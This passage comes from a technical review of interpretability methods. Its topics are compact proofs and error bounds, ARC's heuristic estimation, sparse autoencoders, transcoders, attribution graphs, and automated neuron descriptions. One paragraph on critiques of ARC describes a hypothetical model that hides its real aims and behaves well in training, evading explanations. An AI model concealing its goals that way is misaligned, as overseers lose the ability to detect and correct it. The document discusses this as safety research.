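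More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds at the same proof length. Some proof strategies assume that a number's attention score depends only on its size, and they gave higher bounds for models that fit this assumption more closely. In the strategy with the clearest trend, how closely a model fit the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

### How small errors make a bound empty

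A proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing is less strict, because its replacements are random rather than the most damaging possible.

In an example from Gross and colleagues, attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. For the model they studied most closely, they multiplied the four remainders and found that the result changed the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. Increasing a number by one changes its score by about 7, so this error is harmless. However, a shorter proof needs to avoid this full multiplication.

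They therefore tried to bound the error from each remainder separately. The remainders can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. If every matrix stretches the previous one's error as much as possible, the difference could be as large as 43, which is equivalent to about six whole numbers. A cruder measure of each matrix's size gave 2,732, several times the range of scores across the whole vocabulary. Their best shortcut gave 5.67. A version that takes less computation, growing only in proportion to the number of weights, gave 97. Using it instead of the best shortcut lowered the average guaranteed accuracy from about 60% to 28%.

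The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how the error bound ε grows from one layer to the next:

εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

Here Kₗ is the most that layer l can stretch a difference between two activations, and eₗ is the error added by explaining that layer imperfectly. If K is 2 at every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty. The real error may stay small because the layers' errors partly cancel, but a proof can only use this if someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation that a person could understand. If so, better accounts of the main mechanism won't be enough to prove useful bounds for large models.

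### Extensions since 2024

Yip and colleagues filled the gap in the modular-addition analysis, using a variant of the network with constant attention. If the multilayer perceptron had infinitely many neurons, the sum over neurons would become an integral with a known value, proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)). In the real network, each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. They could use the weights to bound the error, which is the mismatch between the rectangles and the curve, without running every input. They call such a bound informative if it shows that the error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a fairly weak requirement.

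Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compact proofs can evaluate mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method, so the proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied them to networks that combine elements of a group, such as permutations. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had reached contradictory conclusions about this task. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

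*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also aims to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model and task. It describes how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that represents activations at many layers as combinations of shared features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds were informative for single multilayer perceptrons but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the simplified calculation keeps only the strongest. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Adding a training penalty raised this to 60% and barely worsened the crosscoder's reconstruction of activations.

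Other researchers have proved more limited claims about larger models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far a substitute network can differ from the part of a language model that it imitates. The bounds cover a whole region of activations around a sentence, including those produced by swapping words for synonyms. In an early layer of GPT-2, they typically guaranteed that no entry of the reconstructed vector was off by more than 1, but they were much larger in later layers. Searches for bad inputs also found larger errors in those layers, so the larger bounds at least partly reflect real errors.

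Ladner and Althoff reduced the proven error by about 90% by retraining one substitute network for verification. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of single-synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff also had to verify each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot handle the full model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses similar tools on vision models to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs.

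### Giving up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the compact-proofs study, wants to replace proofs with heuristic estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes that such an estimate should treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are related. For example, suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in 1,000. With no other information, the best provable limit is one dangerous answer in 1,000 inputs, because the conditions might always occur together. Presuming independence gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone then shows that both conditions depend on the same word, the estimate goes up.

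This approach suits the kind of noise that ruins worst-case bounds, but it can underestimate, as it did for the noise in Gross and colleagues' attention matrices. When they filled the four remainders with random values, the largest difference was about 1.31, much closer to the true value of just under 1.85 than their best proven bound of 5.67. But the estimate was about four standard deviations too low, so the remainders contained some structure that a presumption of independence would miss.

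The main alternative to ARC's approach is random sampling, which means running the model many times and counting the outcomes. Sampling does badly on rare events, since finding a one-in-a-million failure takes about a million runs. Rare events also make estimators hard to judge. The online essay *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained* points out that always guessing zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. ARC has looked for other standards in its theoretical work. For instance, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

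ARC now works towards the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the model's internal structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC allows the explanation of that structure to be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, because only an algorithm has to use it. ARC therefore doesn't need a short, human-readable account of the noise, but people get a usable estimate without an explanation they can understand.

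The results so far are modest. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, described attempts to estimate how often small language models produce rare outputs. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but not methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the output. ARC then turned to simpler multilayer perceptrons with random weights. It has since reported methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. A network with random weights has no learned behaviour to explain, so success there mainly shows that the methods can handle noise.

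*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an online critique, raises a further problem for safety. If a model hides its real aims and behaves well in training, those aims contribute nothing to its training performance, so an explanation chosen to account for that performance might leave them out. The explanation would have to include them without also using capacity on everything else that doesn't affect performance. In a 2026 comment on the critique, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the plan to find such explanations and use them against misalignment "an ambitious bet".

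## Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

ARC is willing to use explanations that no person can read. Most researchers who study large language models want readable explanations and accept weaker evidence to get them. They first have to choose what parts to divide the model into. The circuits in GPT-2 small and Chinchilla consisted mainly of attention heads, which often have several functions. Single neurons have the same problem because of superposition. Sparse dictionary methods train an extra network to separate the overlapping features, and this network can then process any activation without human help.

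### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction, and there are usually many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Researchers call the entries features too, although an entry need not match anything that the target model represents. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder gives every entry a score and a decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their scores:

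z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation, z is the list of scores, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the scores, and it pushes most scores to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active, which makes the decomposition easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

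The penalty also shrinks the scores that remain. If an activation lies exactly 2 units along one entry, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE gives a score of 1.8 instead of 2. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder scores each by its dot product with the activation. For the activation (1.5, 1.6), the scores are 1.5, 1.6 and 2.18. If k is 1, the encoder keeps only the third score, and the decoder multiplies it by the third direction to return about (1.31, 1.74). The squared error is 0.06, compared with the activation's squared length of 4.81, so one score and one direction approximate the whole vector. The direction still needs a label, which people or other language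 models usually write after reading texts on which it is active.

### Two scores for a dictionary

The first common score is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than guessing the average. The score depends only on the size of the error, but a small part of an activation may strongly affect the model's answer.

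The second score measures how much the target model's prediction loss rises when researchers substitute the reconstruction for the real activation. They often rescale the result so that 100% means the original loss and 0% means the loss after setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale.

Gao and colleagues consider this scale too generous, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss after zeroing is 12.0. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, and a language model may need a great deal of extra training to improve by 0.18. They therefore asked how much pretraining compute a model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the reconstruction substituted at one layer. It would need only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining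 compute.

### Scaling up in 2024

Until 2024, researchers had mostly trained SAEs on small models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) presented SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's publicly available models. The largest had 34 million features. Some of the SAEs' features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI presented a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, which they had trained on 40 billion tokens.

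Many features in such large dictionaries are dead, meaning they never activate. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of Anthropic's 34 million features were alive, and up to 90% died in their own tests when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to model the remaining reconstruction error.

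The error fell predictably as dictionaries grew, but with diminishing returns. With 32 active features, the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results gives an error of about 0.36 for one million entries and 0.30 for 16 million, and it never goes below 0.20. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or structure that a sparse sum can't capture. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of dictionary entries. A dictionary ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and around 45 times the compute if compute per token grows in proportion to n. Larger target models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

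A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee meaningful features. An unlimited dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstructions and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of removing single features from GPT-2 small. The effects were concentrated on the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the output scores, compared with about 60% when they removed a single dimension of the residual stream. This suggests the features are better units than the raw dimensions. However, many of the GPT-4 features were active on texts that did not fit a single meaning.

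### Missing, split and unstable features

Later work has improved the training methods, but the gaps remain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the unexplained remainder "dark matter". They think part of it exists because no dictionary is yet large enough to have a feature for every concept a model might know.

Making the dictionary larger can cause a different problem by splitting general features into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the dictionary grew. A narrow feature can also replace a general one in specific cases, so that a feature for American cities, for example, is no longer active for New York and Los Angeles.

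A model also has no single correct dictionary. Training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so two runs with different random starting values can learn different features but get similar scores. A feature that appears in only one run may be an artefact of that run. Ameisen and colleagues list this lack of a canonical set of features among the known limitations of SAEs.

Even good features can be too numerous to read. If 100 features are active at each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 100,000 feature activations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson note that many features concern syntax or particular words and are irrelevant to safety. They averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, which in this example would leave 100 features to read. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100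 without a 9 in it, the most active turn-level features related to incorrect answers in number puzzles, while the most active per-token features related to numerical reasoning.

A language model chose the averaged features over the per-token features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time from the averaged features, compared with 95% from the per-token features. The 77% figure measures plausibility, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

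### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but it doesn't show how the model computed that activation. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a multilayer perceptron's output from its input, using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

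Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the multilayer perceptron there and at every later layer:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

In these formulas, xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ is the vector of feature activations there, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the layer's multilayer perceptron. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The cross-layer design makes circuits shorter because models often strengthen the same feature across several layers, and one transcoder feature can represent that feature in all of them. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

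A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every multilayer perceptron and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text may be higher. Errors add up because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier ones. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% in the small model, with 88 active features per token. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, even with 235 active features per token.

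### Attribution graphs

To explain the answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position takes from each of the others. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations. They also add back the difference between each multilayer perceptron's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The resulting "local" replacement model gives exactly the same answer as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

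With all this fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a weight. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges between features, input tokens and possible outputs. The corrections appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 1.5 from an error node. The total is 6.5, so 23% of the feature's input is unexplained.

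On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the words. Errors can dominate on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

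Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also don't show why the model attends to particular tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again. It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", a mechanism that older work on induction heads had already explained. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the right option, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may answer a question because its "can't answer" features have been switched off.

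The method takes a lot of compute up front to train the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,844 hours. Others can reuse a trained transcoder, and the open-source tool circuit-tracer builds graphs from existing transcoders. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so software first removes the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

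*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which included the Dallas experiment, applied the method to Haiku. When it worked, an experienced person could often see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, with further time needed for validation. But it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. If failures take as long as successes, each useful explanation takes about four times as much work as a single attempt.

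### How Haiku planned a rhyme

In one of the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme at the end, rather than settle on the rhyme first and write towards it.

The attribution graph for "rabbit" suggested that Haiku planned the rhyme. Features on the final "it" of the first line activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". These ending features were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. They then promoted features for saying "rabbit" at the end of that line.

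Since this graph described the local replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its claims on Haiku itself:

- **The last word.** They suppressed the features for planned words and rhyming sounds at the line break, or added features for others. This strongly changed the probabilities of the last word.
- **The place.** They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, trying one token position at a time. The intervention had an effect only at the line break.
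- **The words in between.** A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.
- **The whole line.** They repeated the interventions and let Haiku rewrite the entire line, with 500 samples for each experiment. Haiku changed the structure of the line so that it could end in the new word.
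- **Other poems.** They added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases.

In the test of place, adding the "green" feature late in the line didn't work, which suggests that the feature doesn't merely make the word "green" more likely wherever it is active. The test on other poems shows that a planned word can shape a line, but not that the plan came from the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The evidence that the rhyme leads to the plan comes from the experiments with rhyming sounds. One "rabbit" intervention produced a line about "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

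The evidence on how often Haiku plans is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The graphs don't show whether Haiku improvised in the rest or the transcoder lacked features for the planned words. The size of the interventions also suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they add a feature, they often set it much higher than normal.

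### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph describes only one prompt, because its attention patterns, error nodes and active features all come from that prompt. The rabbit graph therefore can't show that Haiku plans its other couplets. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and say their choice of examples is biased towards what their tools can detect.

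The direct weight between two transcoder features is the same for every prompt. It is the dot product of what the first feature writes to the residual stream and what the second reads from it. These weights could in principle describe mechanisms for all inputs at once, but many of the largest ones connect features that never appeared together in about 150 million tokens of text, so they probably have no effect on ordinary inputs. Giving more weight to pairs that are active together makes the connections easier to interpret, but it can miss cases where one feature always switches another off.

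The weights were clearer when Ameisen and colleagues limited them to features that were active on simple addition problems. In Haiku, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes features for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active on a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995, the year of the volume. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in more than one prompt, though addition is an unusually tidy kind of problem.

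Claims about the whole model need tests on many prompts. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72. The test's design may explain part of this agreement, because keeping attention fixed makes some direct effects almost certain to match the graph.

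A broader test compared how the same change affected later activations in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors but did slightly worse on this test, so a dictionary can reproduce activations better without being more faithful to the mechanism.

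The cross-layer design may be partly responsible. Suppose the original model computes B from A at one layer and C from B at the next. A cross-layer transcoder can write both B and C from a single feature for A, which incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two active features. The graph will then show A leading directly to C, without B as a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an online essay, demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a toy model with a known circuit. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

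## Automated descriptions of neurons and features

People can't label millions of neurons or dictionary features by hand, so researchers use language models to write and score the descriptions. Researchers now rely heavily on these scores, but a description can score well and still be wrong about when a feature is active or what it does.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

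1. GPT-4 reads texts on which a neuron is highly active, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of the pattern.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This step is the simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0.

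Suppose a neuron has activations of 6 and 10 on the last two words of "The fee is due on 3 May" and 0 on the other five. If the description is "dates", the simulator might predict 10 for both words, which gives a correlation of 0.96 with the actual activations. If the description is "months", it might predict 10 for "May" alone, which still gives 0.84.

Bills and colleagues ran this procedure on all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was 0.151. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The method also did worse on larger target models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

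OpenAI acknowledged that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. Two neurons that activate on full stops would get the same description and score, even if one makes the next word start with a capital letter and the other helps the model count sentences.

### Cheaper scores

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer predicts a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with simpler questions. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so most of the difficulty is in predicting whether it is active at all.

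In detection, the scorer reads a description and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A description that identifies the right words but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. A third method, embedding, uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are.

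The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. The estimates in the first three rows are for scoring with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The last column gives the rank correlation between the scores and human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the features' activations.

| Score | Estimated cost | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
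| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Writing the descriptions costs less than checking them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features would cost $200. At the prices in the table, detection scores for the same features would cost $5,880, about 29 times as much.

The texts that the explainer reads also affect the description. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the texts with the strongest activations, the descriptions were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range of activations produced broader descriptions, some too broad to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest activations would favour the narrow descriptions.

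### Every neuron in an 8-billion-parameter model

Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score much higher than neurons. The research organisation Transluce nevertheless chose to describe neurons, which already exist in the target model and so don't require a dictionary. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), its researchers described all 458,752 neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

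They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that they had fine-tuned to simulate activations picked the best description for each neuron, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those. For each neuron in the full set, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini then wrote 25 candidate descriptions for positive activations and 25 for negative ones, and the simulator chose among them. The descriptions cost about $16,000 and the simulation about $5,000, or $0.046 per neuron in total.

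Choi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter explainer on some of these descriptions. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but they used the GPT-4o-mini explainer for the public database because it was faster for them to run.

To compare the database with human work, one of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand. This took six hours, and the researcher could revise each description to raise its simulator score. On new texts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The simulator may have been biased towards the automated descriptions, because it was trained on similar ones. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. At the researcher's speed, a person would need about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work, to write one description for every neuron.

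These results show that automated descriptions can match human ones on this score. However, each neuron's descriptions were scored on 20 texts with very high activations and five random texts, so the score depends little on weaker activations. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

### Precision and causal effect

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of every 10,000 tokens, all of them in deadlines, and its description is "dates". The description covers those 100 tokens and another 400 in other kinds of dates.

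- Recall is the share of the neuron's active tokens that the description covers, here 100/100, or 1.
- Precision is the share of the tokens covered by the description on which the neuron is active, here 100/500, or 0.2.

If the only dates in the neuron's top-activating texts are deadlines, the description "dates" will look perfect on those texts. Adding an equal number of random inactive tokens doesn't help much, because "dates" wrongly covers only 400 of the 9,900 inactive tokens, or about 4%. On 100 active and 100 random inactive tokens, a scorer relying on "dates" would make about four mistakes and be right 98% of the time. The low precision shows up only if the test includes plenty of dates that are not deadlines.

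*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them in a sentence. They also collected words on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

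The original scores missed these errors partly because each used only ten texts, five with top activations and five random. If a description wrongly includes a word that occurs in one text in 1,000, there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will contain it.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test. Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly ambiguous.

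A second test measured causal effects. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into the model's run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, using groups of neurons with relevant descriptions. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their description scores worked no better than choosing them at random. It did work better for numbers, but choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better still.

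The descriptions are not the only cause of these failures. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and they suggest that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. If so, even a perfectly accurate description of when a neuron is active would fail the causal test.

### Descriptions based on outputs

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. The feature's detection score was only 0.6. In the same layer, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects.

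*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) uses two methods to find how a feature affects the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, which shows the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 short texts and records the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the list of tokens. Both methods need far less compute than a search through a large body of text.

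The researchers tested the descriptions on features and neurons from four models. In the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the target model wrote text while the researchers amplified the feature, and they repeated this with two random features. A judge model then had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

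Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, while those based on outputs did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources usually did best on both tests, though Transluce's descriptions remained slightly ahead on the input test. Both inputs and outputs matter because a feature can, for example, be active in passages about business and competition and promote the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

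The input test is lenient. The "dates" description would pass if just one of the five sentences mentioned a deadline and the neutral sentences left the neuron inactive. The output test is noisy, and it measures a feature's effects at unusually high values rather than normal ones.

Output-based descriptions can also help to find inputs that activate features that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and generated prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the multilayer perceptrons. Many features may therefore seem dead only because the original sample lacked texts that activate them.

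### Similar scores for random networks

A feature may also score highly even though the model never learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

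In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. The random networks did well because a word that always enters the network as the same vector stays recognisable even after random processing. An SAE can find a feature for that word, and a language model can describe that feature accurately. The description may be faithful to the feature without revealing anything the network learned.

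The features did differ in other ways. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while many features in the random networks were active on only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how abstract features are and including random networks as a baseline. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones by their description scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. They argue that chess is a poor comparison, because rare words in language tend to carry specific meanings,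 whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Paulo and colleagues report that their test of causal effects separates trained SAEs from random ones, but they randomised the SAE and not the target model, so this doesn't show that the test can distinguish a trained model from a random one.

### Unstable scores

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a feature keeps its score when researchers repeat the procedure with small changes. The team used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the source of the texts, the random sample drawn from it, the explainer model and the wording of the description. They measured reliability as

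reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. Values below 0.5 count as poor. A low value can also mean that the features differ little from one another, which leaves little variance in the numerator.

Detection was the most stable score overall. Its reliability was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.93 for Apertus when only the wording of the description changed, but fell to 0.18 and 0.07 with a new random sample of texts. Fuzzing was unreliable in every comparison, with a reliability below 0.3 even when only the wording changed. The good agreement between fuzzing scores and human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study may therefore depend on how the descriptions were phrased.

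Much of this variation was not visible in the averages. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources of text, but when features were ranked by detection or simulation score, the top ten in one random sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who uses these scores to pick features for closer study may get a different list each time.

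The procedure also affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Published comparisons between SAEs may therefore partly reflect the choice of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer per model and at most a few hundred features, and don't claim the result holds everywhere. They still consider automated description the most scalable way to interpret features, and recommend repeating the scoring on several random samples.

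### Agents that run experiments

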